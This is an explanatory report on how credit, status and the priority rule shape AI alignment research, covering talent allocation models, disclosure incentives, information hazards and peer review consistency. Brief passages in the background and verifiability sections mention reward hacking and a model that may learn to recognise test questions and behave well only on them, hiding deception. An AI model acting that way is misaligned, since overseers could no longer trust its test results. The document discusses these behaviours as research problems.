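# Recognition and Status in AI Alignment Research and Their Effect on Talent and Disclosure

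## Background: how researchers are rewarded and where alignment research is done

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It ranges from theory about the goals a very capable system might pursue to experiments on current models, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest.

Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety, and most available figures cover the whole field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They find that many researchers use the term only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. How the field is defined affects careers, because it influences whose papers people in the field read and whom politicians and journalists treat as experts.

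### Recognition, status and other motives

Recognition is the credit a researcher receives for a particular piece of work, such as citations, a prize, or a job. Status is the general standing of a person or role in a community. It comes from past recognition, but also from affiliation and visibility, so a new employee of a famous company has some status before publishing anything there.

Status affects whether people look at a researcher's next piece of work and how they receive it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose applicants for a small team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he has to vet a stranger, whereas hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Favoring people one already knows seems to be common. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites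 a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

Researchers also work for pay, out of curiosity and from a wish to prevent harm. These motives often favour the same project as recognition does, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. They can also conflict. Take an invented doctoral student, Hanna, who has to choose between two projects:

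- The first is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that measures how often chatbots give dangerous instructions in less common languages. It would take six months and almost certainly lead to a paper that others cite.
- The second is a study of whether a popular training method removes a model's tendency to deceive or only teaches the model to hide it. It would take two years and might end with nothing to show.

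The benchmark would bring Hanna more recognition. It would also be better for her pay, since companies hire partly on published papers and she would have one sooner. She believes the deception study would do more to prevent harm if it worked, but she puts the odds of that at one in five. She is most curious about a mathematical puzzle in the second project that has nothing to do with safety. If she chooses the benchmark, an observer cannot tell whether she wanted the citations, needed the salary or thought one in five was too low. The same difficulty affects most evidence about why real researchers make the choices they do.

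### Four settings for the work

The *AI safety technical research career review* from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists major AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits as the usual places of work. Some researchers work without an institution, and a few governments run institutes that test AI models.

University researchers succeed by publishing peer-reviewed papers that others cite. These papers help them win grants, attract students and get a permanent post. Universities offer more freedom to choose a topic than most employers, but they pay much less. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Universities also lack computing power. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they must join a company to study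 the best models, and that work without access to those models can feel less relevant. Some company employees report having little more access than academics do, so this belief may come partly from the companies' prestige.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Managers and colleagues at these companies judge whether a project succeeded, and they can value a result highly if it changes how the company trains or tests a model, even if nobody outside hears of it. The companies were once closer to universities in this respect. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, and suspects that this is harder now. Since about 2022, companies have also restricted what their staff may publish. An employee can therefore be well paid and well regarded within the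 company while receiving little public recognition for particular results.

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models, succeed when companies or governments use their work, but to survive they also need a small number of grantmakers to think well of them. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment, so most of these groups depend on philanthropists who worry about advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on the transition to advanced AI. That figure comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

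Independent researchers live on grants, savings or other jobs. Many publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the rationalist community, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. For them, success means that established researchers read and answer their posts, which may lead to a grant or a job. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, even for people who work in alignment professionally. Applicants can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong.

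A researcher's standing in one setting does not always carry over to another. Krueger has written that claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to regard its users as overconfident beginners, so posts that earn a newcomer respect on the forum could hurt their reputation in a university department. Some researchers do move between settings. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later joined the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers who expect to make such moves have reason to care how several audiences will judge their work.

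### From fringe topic to competitive field

Modern alignment research grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent researchers credit his writings on the dangers of self-improving AI, and his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. A few established academics then took up the subject. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

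The subject took a more conventional scientific form in the mid-2010s, which *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) treats as the field's formal beginning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives much of the credit to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophical worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Machine learning researchers could run experiments on such problems without first accepting any view on whether AI could end the world. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded a centre for this work at the University of California, Berkeley.

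The rest of the profession came to respect alignment research later. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. A student who chose the topic in those years could expect little credit from an ordinary computer science department. Those who chose it anyway probably cared more about the problem, or about the respect of the small group already working on it, than about academic standing.

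That has changed. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications have surged at MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Technical safety jobs can also be very hard to get, according to 80,000 Hours.

Growth was uneven across the field. The field began with agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners for which MIRI was known. This research made up 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Some of the yearly shares in that analysis are based on fewer than 50 papers, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The literature also grew quickly, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean that fewer people do this work.

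Estimates of the field's size vary with the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists organisations and estimates the full-time staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The total is about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022, although part of the increase may come from a longer list of organisations. McAleese also estimated that there were about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but accepted that this was too high after a reader who was active at the time recalled at most 30 people.

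McAleese's table also roughly divides technical staff by setting, with about 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, about 130 in university groups, and most of the others at nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes. The company figures may be low, since one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the table lists 30. Even so, the companies have few people working on safety compared with their other work. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

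The table lists hardly any independent researchers because the method starts from organisations, and it probably misses many academics for a similar reason. A university researcher, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, objected that the post measures the staff of self-described safety organisations and leaves out people who do the same work under another name. In the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) also considers 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. She argues that the field has far too few people, so she had no obvious reason to inflate the number. A few thousand is therefore a reasonable estimate for the field, including policy work. The number of technical alignment researchers is smaller, and nobody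 has counted them well.

### Hard-to-verify success and information hazards

Two conditions make rewards in this field unusual. The first is that success is hard to verify. It is easier to verify in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer or better aligned. If a team announces a method that improves a model's programming, other people can test the model on programming tasks. But suppose a team trains a model to stop lying, and its false answers on a test fall from 20 in 100 to one. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise test questions and behave well only on those. The score is the same in both cases, and the difference may not appear until people rely on the model for something important.

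The problem gets worse as models improve. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that when a model knows more than its human supervisors, it is harder to supervise, and harder to tell whether supervision has removed the unwanted behaviour. They describe a partial remedy called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. The ordinary person tries to get good behaviour out of the model, and the expert then grades the result. Researchers can test supervision methods this way today, but the results will help with future models only if methods that work when an expert can check them also work when no expert exists.

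Some alignment work is legible, meaning that an outsider, reviewer or manager can readily see its quality or importance. For example, anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether an attack makes it give forbidden instructions. Hanna's benchmark would also be legible, but her deception study might remain hard to judge even after she had finished it. When reviewers and employers cannot check whether a project made AI safer, they have to judge it by what they can see, which favors legible work whether or not it matters more. *Mind the Gap!* describes a related habit in the field, the use of benchmarks and simulated attacks as stand-ins for alignment. Critics call this safetywashing, a term for presenting work as safety research when it mainly advances capabilities or a company's image.

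The second condition is that some results may be information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. In alignment, the usual fear is that a finding will speed up the development of dangerous AI. For example, a team might study why models lose track of long tasks, in order to predict when they will fail, and discover the cause. The discovery would help anyone who has to supervise a model, but publishing it would also advance capabilities research, because any AI company could use it to build models that work alone for longer.

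Even a warning can have this effect. The early AI safety field kept fairly quiet, partly for fear that public attention would start a race towards superintelligent AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then became a bestseller and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The book also spread concern about the risks, so it is impossible to establish whether it did more harm than good. Since people cannot judge this even in hindsight, a researcher with a new result has little chance of knowing in advance whether publishing it will do more harm than good.

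Some alignment researchers have been cautious about publishing, and MIRI went as far as to keep most of its new results private. But researchers who withhold a discovery risk losing credit for it, because credit customarily goes to whoever makes it public first.

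## How credit for being first steers effort and sharing

The custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first is usually called the priority rule. In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise modest scientists fought so bitterly over who had discovered something first. He argued that scientists treat a discovery as a kind of property, but once they publish it they cannot stop others from using it, so all they own is the recognition for having found it. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* lists some of the forms of recognition Merton meant: naming a discovery after its discoverer, prizes such as the Nobel, membership of a learned academy and a place in the history books.

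The priority rule gives credit only to whoever is first. Merton quoted the French scientist François Arago, who held that priority could depend on a difference of days, hours or even minutes. The rule encourages researchers to publish quickly, but also to keep their work secret until it is ready, since a hint could help a rival. Galileo avoided this conflict in 1610 by announcing an observation of Saturn as an anagram. His rivals could learn nothing from it, but he could later unscramble it to prove that he had been first. According to Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), sharing findings openly became a norm of science only around 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared.

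### Cumulative advantage

Being first does not guarantee credit. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's famous proof about quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists had more reason to care, and became known for it. Rubin and Schneider use this case to argue that scientists give credit individually, with no central body deciding who gets it. Each scientist credits whoever they happen to associate with a discovery, and a person's reputation is the sum of these choices.

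Merton described a related pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), where a well-known scientist tends to get more credit than an unknown one for similar work. That credit attracts money and good colleagues, which make further success more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Merton saw some good in it, because established scientists have the self-assurance to take on risky but important problems and to draw attention to what they find.

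Rubin and Schneider used a computer simulation to see whether contacts alone could produce such an advantage. Each simulated community had 100 scientists, and newcomers tended to form links with people who already had many. Two scientists made the same discovery independently. Everyone else credited whichever discoverer they heard about through their closest contact, and a two-thirds majority decided the winner. When one social group had entered the field earlier than another, its members won 42.3% of contests against the later group, lost 16.7% and tied the rest.

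Nobody in the simulation was prejudiced or less able. The gap soon closed if the later group grew to half the field, but it could last indefinitely if that group stayed at a tenth and people strongly preferred contacts from their own group. The network was invented, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in any real field.

### Why selfish researchers may spread out

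Although the pursuit of credit seems to cause quarrels and unfairness, Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that it can also make a scientific community more successful. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a person is more likely to succeed with crystallography. If each chemist simply picks the method more likely to work, nobody builds models, and the community never finds the structure if model-building is the only way to find it.

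Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so joining a crowded method is like buying a ticket in a lottery that has already sold many. Suppose there are N chemists, with n of them on crystallography. Write p₁(n) for the chance that crystallography succeeds with n people, and p₂ for the same function for model-building. A chemist gains by leaving crystallography when

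p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n.

The left side is the chemist's chance of the prize after moving to model-building, which then has one more person. The right side is the chemist's present chance. A split is stable when nobody using either method would gain by moving to the other. Kitcher showed that under some conditions the stable split is very close to the best one for the community, so the selfish chemists do better than the high-minded ones.

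Kitcher did not think that only selfishness could keep people on an unpopular approach. A few geologists kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to rule it out, and he thought their stubbornness was good for geology. Loyalty to a laboratory or a country can also have this effect.

The philosopher Michael Strevens used a similar model in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why runners-up get no credit. Society gains a great deal from a discovery the first time and usually much less when another team repeats it. Rewarding only the first success therefore ties a researcher's reward to society's gain. Researchers weigh an approach's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it. More of them choose the approach that looks best, but some choose others.

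### An example with ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers share a goal and can each work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ). Each added person raises an approach's chance of success by less than the one before, and the chance never exceeds 0.8 for A or 0.4 for B. The two approaches succeed or fail independently.

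The people working on a successful approach share one unit of credit equally, so each person's expected credit is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

| People on A and B | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.078 | none | 0.777 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.796 |
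| 8 and 2 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.804 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.804 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.795 |

If all ten start on A, each expects 0.078. Anyone who moves to B alone would expect 0.120, so someone moves. The nine left on A now expect 0.085 each, and one of them would expect 0.102 by joining B, so another moves.

People stop switching when eight work on A and two on B. A person on A expects 0.094 and would get only 0.088 as the third person on B. A person on B expects 0.102 and would get only 0.085 as the ninth person on A. No other split is stable. With seven on A and three on B, for instance, a person on B expects 0.088 but would get 0.094 as the eighth person on A. The stable split is also best for the group, although seven and three is worse only in the fourth decimal place.

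Now suppose colleagues recognise only half of the successes on B. B is as likely to work as before, but the expected credit for working on it halves. Each of the two people on B now expects 0.051 and could get 0.085 on A, so one leaves. The other expects 0.060 alone on B and could get 0.078 as the tenth person on A, so that person leaves too. Nobody would gain by returning to B, and the chance that at least one approach works falls back from 0.804 to 0.777.

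One person would stay with B if colleagues recognised at least about 65% of its successes, since 0.65 × 0.120 is roughly 0.078. Two people would stay if colleagues recognised at least about 84%.

The fall to 0.777 assumes that a success on B is useful even if nobody recognises it. That could be true of a training method that makes models safer, if companies use it even though nobody can prove that it does, but it would not be true of a theory that nobody reads. If unrecognised successes on B are useless, the split of eight and two gives only a 0.779 chance of a useful result, so the group loses almost nothing when everyone moves to A.

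### When credit-seeking does not spread people out

The example gives credit to both approaches when both succeed, which favours B more than a strict priority rule would. Suppose instead that only the first approach to succeed earns credit, and that each is equally likely to be first when both succeed. One person working alone on B would then expect 0.074, less than the 0.078 from joining the others on A, so everyone works on A even if colleagues recognise every success. A strict priority rule can therefore crowd people onto the more popular approach when a success on the less popular one is likely to come second. Kitcher's chemists did not have this problem because he assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed.

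Crowding can also occur when an approach needs many people before it is likely to succeed. Kitcher modelled this with a chance of success that rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose a hundred researchers can choose between two approaches, whose chances level off at 0.5 and 0.4 once each has thirty people. If everyone is on the better approach, each person has a 0.005 chance of getting the credit. Someone who leaves alone has only about a 0.0013 chance of making the other approach work, so nobody leaves. But if the head of a ten-person laboratory moves the whole group, the other approach has about a 0.10 chance of success, or 0.010 per person, twice what they had before. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy in laboratories can make a scientific community more flexible.

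A community could also give some projects more credit than others. *Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit* describes a model in which researchers choose among projects of varying importance and difficulty. If credit matches a project's importance and is split equally among those who succeed at it, the researchers' choices will in general not be the best for society. Giving some projects more credit than their importance warrants can improve the result. In the ten-researcher example, doubling the credit for each recognised success on B would exactly offset the half of successes that go unrecognised, and two people would return to B. A community could do this only if it knew which approach it was underrating.

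*Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the priority rule might fail to direct scientists well. Models of credit-seeking therefore give no general reason to trust or distrust it. The outcome depends on how people share credit, how quickly an approach responds to more effort, and whether colleagues can tell that it worked.

### When to share a partial result

The priority rule also affects what researchers do with a finding that could lead to a bigger one. If they publish it, they get some credit immediately but give up their head start. In 1994, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David described this as a conflict between the norm of full disclosure and the urge to win priority races. For example, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one. They then lost the race to build the first, apparently in part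 because their paper had spurred on other teams.

Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, modelled two equally productive scientists deciding whether to publish an intermediate result. In his model, the credit for publishing outweighed the disadvantage of helping the competitor. Heesen extended the analysis to any number of scientists, who may differ in speed, and to projects with stages of different difficulty.

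The pay-offs are easiest to follow with two equally fast researchers and a project of two stages, each worth 16 points of credit. One of them has just finished the first stage:

- If she publishes, she gets 16 points. Both researchers then start the second stage together, so she has an even chance of another 16. Her expected total is 16 + 8 = 24.
- If she holds the result back, she starts the second stage while her rival is still on the first. Suppose the two stages take equally long on average. She then has an even chance of finishing the project before her rival finishes the first stage, which would bring her all 32 points. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and takes the credit for it, and she has an even chance of the last 16 points. Her expected total is ½ × 32 + ½ × 8 = 20.

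She should publish. But if the second stage takes only a third as long as the first, her chance of finishing the project before the rival catches up rises to three-quarters. Holding the result back is then worth ¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8 = 26. Publishing is still worth 24, so she should hold back.

These calculations assume that a breakthrough is equally likely in any week, no matter how long a person has been working. Heesen defends this assumption by citing studies in which the output of scientists and inventors fits the pattern quite well.

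The rival faces the same choice. The table gives a researcher's expected credit for the whole project, calculated at the start. The right-hand column is one of Heesen's own examples, and the middle column applies the same rules to equally hard stages.

| Researcher's policy and rival's policy | Stages equally hard | Second stage three times as quick |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 16 | 16 |
| Researcher holds back, rival shares | 14 | 17 |
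| Researcher shares, rival holds back | 18 | 15 |
| Both hold back | 16 | 16 |

When the stages are equally hard, sharing brings more credit whatever the rival does. When the second stage is much quicker, holding back does.

Heesen proved a general version of this. If every stage earns at least as much credit per expected month of work as any later stage, researchers who want to maximize their credit will share every stage they finish. This is a sufficient condition but not always a necessary one. The condition holds in the middle column but not in the right-hand one, where the second stage earns the same credit for a third of the work.

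A researcher's speed affects the incentive to share. In another of Heesen's examples, one scientist works three times as fast as the other, and the stages are equally hard. If both share, the faster scientist expects 24 points and the slower one 8. Holding back would lower the faster scientist's expected score by only 0.75 points and the slower one's by 2.25. The faster scientist therefore has less reason to share, though sharing is still better for both.

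Strevens disagrees with Heesen about sharing before a discovery is complete. He thinks every scientist would be better off if all of them shared, but each does better by keeping quiet, so they need an agreement to share. Their different assumptions explain part of the disagreement. Strevens allows for the possibility that nobody completes the project, in which case sharing can raise everyone's chances. In Heesen's model somebody always completes it, so one competitor's gain is another's loss.

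Heesen's explanation also covers only results worth publishing on their own. Raw data, details of methods and small observations earn little credit, and he cites surveys in which researchers are far less likely to share them. He proposes giving credit for smaller publications and for sharing crucial details. The same reasoning would apply to failed experiments, which rarely lead to a paper even though knowing about them can save other researchers months of work.

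### What the priority rule does in practice

Evidence on how much being first is worth comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. *Scooped!* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, uses the archive's deposit and release dates to find cases in which two teams independently solved the same structure at almost the same time. The losing team had deposited its work before the winner's became public, so the paper compares teams that had both nearly finished.

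Being scooped carried a limited penalty. Scooped teams were about 2.5% less likely to publish their work and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. The effects on their careers were modest. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a larger penalty, which matters because researchers choose projects based on the penalty they expect.

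Runners-up in structural biology still get four-fifths of the usual citations, so in this respect the field is closer to the version of the ten-researcher example that rewards both approaches than to the strict version. But the study covers only teams that deposited a structure. It could miss people who gave up when they heard that a rival was ahead, and their loss may have been much greater.

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied how racing affects quality. They estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but did them less well, according to standard measures of how closely a structure fits the experimental data. The pattern was weaker among scientists at large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing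 first, so haste is a more likely explanation than important proteins being harder to study. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

Cumulative advantage is harder to measure, because famous scientists may get more citations simply for doing better work. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang addressed this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by studying papers that scientists published before they won a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment could not change the quality of a paper already in print. The three researchers compared citations to these papers with citations to similar papers by scientists who did not get the appointment.

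Citations rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known. The result suggests that biomedical readers do not judge a paper mainly by its author's latest honour. Status could still create a strong cumulative advantage over a career, since it can also bring money, students and time, which improve later work.

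### Two assumptions that alignment strains

In all these models, people can tell when someone has succeeded. Kitcher assumed that people could recognise any answer as right or wrong, as they usually can with a proposed structure for a molecule. Alignment researchers often lack such a check, so a project like Hanna's deception study resembles approach B with half of its successes unrecognised. In that version of the example, everyone who wants credit leaves B, and only people with some other reason to work on it remain. Researchers disagree about which alignment topics are neglected in this way.

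A community can also reward findings that do not hold up. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Kitcher and Strevens's case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If the first result earns most of the credit and a repeat earns little, few people will spend a year checking someone else's work. In alignment, a researcher could get a good job by mistakenly claiming that a method prevents deception, long before anyone tested the claim properly.

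Azoulay's study of biomedicine found that status made more difference to citations when a paper's quality was unclear. Status may therefore count for more in alignment than in most of biomedicine, because quality is harder to judge, although nobody has repeated the study in alignment. Rushed work would also be harder to detect. Hill and Stein could measure how racing affected the quality of protein structures because structural biology has agreed standards, but no comparable measure exists for studies of whether a model is deceptive.

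The models of sharing assume that publication does no harm. Heesen starts from the view that scientific work has the most social value when it is widely shared. In his model, a researcher may lose credit by publishing, but nobody else is worse off except a competitor. Suppose that the first stage of the project is an information hazard, such as the discovery of why models lose track of long tasks. The researcher with two equally hard stages still expects 24 points if she publishes and 20 if she holds the result back until she has finished the project. Neither figure includes the harm to other people. If she keeps the work private permanently, she gets nothing unless someone finds a way to credit unpublished work, and her rival eventually gets all 32 points.

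Competition can also produce secrecy unrelated to caution. A company that builds the first AI system able to do some valuable job may earn far more from that last step than from all the research leading up to it. Heesen's researchers hold back partial results in this situation. The company would then have reason to keep private both a discovery about long tasks and a safety finding that revealed how its models work.

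How much good a cautious researcher does by withholding a result depends on how many others are looking for it. If one person takes a year on average to find it, and she has one equally fast rival who will publish, withholding it delays publication by about a year. With nine such rivals, the delay is about six weeks. Six weeks may still help if other people can use the time to prepare, but she gives up as much credit for it as she would for a year's delay.

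## Recognition through academic venues

Researchers who decide to publish usually start with a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before reviewers have approved it. Machine learning researchers post most of their preprints on arXiv, a free online archive. Many then submit the paper to a conference, because conferences matter more than journals in machine learning.

### From preprint to citation

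Suppose Hanna chose the benchmark and has finished it. Posting the paper on arXiv gives her a public date within days, which protects her claim to be first if another team releases a similar benchmark a month later. Other researchers can cite the preprint at once. But a hiring committee can infer little about its quality from the posting, because arXiv's moderators do not referee papers.

A conference can take months to decide whether to accept a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 review process at NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Authors had to submit by May 28. They saw the first reviews on August 3, had a week to answer them, and learned the decision on September 28. The organisers accepted 2,334 of 9,122 papers, or 25.6%. Most accepted papers were presented as posters,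 while 260 received a "spotlight" and 55 an oral presentation.

Acceptance would give Hanna a mark of quality that people outside her subject can recognize, and it would help her supervisor win grants. The reviewers gain much less. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 in 2021, all unpaid and anonymous to authors.

Citations usually take the longest to arrive, because other people must first finish their own work. A conference may add few readers to a paper that is already popular. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Acceptance probably matters more for someone like Hanna, whose preprint few people would otherwise notice.

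### How consistent reviewers are

NeurIPS organisers have twice tested how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. In 2014 they sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees and compared the decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021, without telling the committees which papers had a second set of reviewers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
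| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row shows how often the committees would disagree if they chose papers at random. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a wide margin. Of the 882 papers, 302 were accepted by at least one committee and 99 by both.

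An accepted paper therefore had about a 50% chance of being accepted by a second committee. A student with two papers of that standard under review has roughly a one in four chance of having both rejected. Luck evens out over a long career, but a student may apply for jobs with only two or three papers.

The committees were even less consistent in awarding higher honours. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers for spotlights or oral presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. An employer who ranks an oral presentation at NeurIPS above other accepted papers is relying mostly on chance.

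Careless reviewing does not seem to be the main cause, since even co-authors who ranked their joint papers in 2021 disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, blame the subjectivity of reviewers' judgements. They traced what happened to 680 of the papers NeurIPS rejected, and concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using records from ICLR, another leading conference, and its simulation for 2021 gave almost the same rate of disagreement as the NeurIPS experiment.

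These figures cover machine learning as a whole. Reviewers of alignment papers may disagree more, since they often cannot check whether a method achieves its aim.

Reviewers are also an unreliable safeguard against harmful publications. NeurIPS reviewers can flag a paper for ethical review, but in the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. A paper containing an information hazard is also often on arXiv before a reviewer sees it.

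### Well-known names and social media

NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, and there is good evidence that this affects which papers they recommend. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested it at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, and published the results as *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*. Each paper had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The odds of recommending a paper were higher among reviewers who saw the names: 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from top universities and 2.10 times for papers from top companies. For example, if a reviewer who could not see the names had a 25% chance of recommending a top company's paper, one who could see them would have about a 41% chance.

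Preprints weaken the protection of anonymous review. A reviewer who has seen a preprint on social media already knows who wrote it. Reviewers are more likely to have seen it when its authors are famous or work for a frontier AI company, so these authors may keep much of the advantage that anonymity should remove.

It is less clear whether promotion on social media also brings citations. In *Tweets to Citations* (2024), Weissburg and colleagues studied more than 8,000 papers that two popular accounts had shared on Twitter. The median citation count of these papers was two to three times that of similar papers from the same years and venues. But the people running the accounts may have picked papers that would have been cited often anyway.

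A randomised experiment avoids that problem. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch and colleagues, eleven life scientists with large Twitter followings, repeatedly picked five articles from the same month's issue of a journal and tweeted about one chosen at random. The promoted articles got about three times as many downloads at first. After three years they had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could easily be chance. Machine learning researchers rely more on Twitter to find papers, so the effect could be larger in their field, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that promotion doubles citations.

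### Which alignment work suits reviewers

Legible work such as Hanna's benchmark suits a machine learning conference well. A new attack or training method also does, because reviewers can compare its results with earlier ones.

Conceptual work is harder to publish in academic venues. Nate Soares of MIRI complained about this in a 2018 account of the institute's research, which aimed at what he called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The algorithm had no practical use, but Soares was excited that researchers could now write down some theory of the subject, which they could not do a few years earlier.

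Soares knew of no AI venue that would take a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". He thought this was partly because Y usually sounds obvious once stated. He also admitted that trying to please academic reviewers had made his own papers worse at explaining what he had been confused about.

Reviewers can reasonably answer this complaint by saying that a statement that sounds obvious may have taken years of hard thought or may just be obvious, and that a reviewer who was never confused has trouble telling which. Soares himself conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate. A conference that freely accepted papers whose claims sound obvious would also accept many that had cleared up nothing.

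Other researchers have since described a similar gap. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, written by the organisers of an alignment conference, argues that most safety work at machine learning conferences concerns near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. The organisers think this focus is partly justified, because capable models now exist to test ideas on, but they see no suitable venue for long-term and mathematically abstract work. They were founding a publication for such work, which gave them an interest in concluding that existing venues were inadequate.

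### Why some researchers do not submit

Some alignment researchers do not try to publish in academic venues at all. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger retold a few conversations in which he had urged people outside universities to do so. They gave three reasons:

- They could already talk to everyone they wanted to, because those people worked with them. Krueger answered that papers would reach strangers with useful expertise.
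- They did not know how to write machine learning papers. He suggested that they learn, or hire someone who could help.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that funders might have to make grants conditional on legible work.

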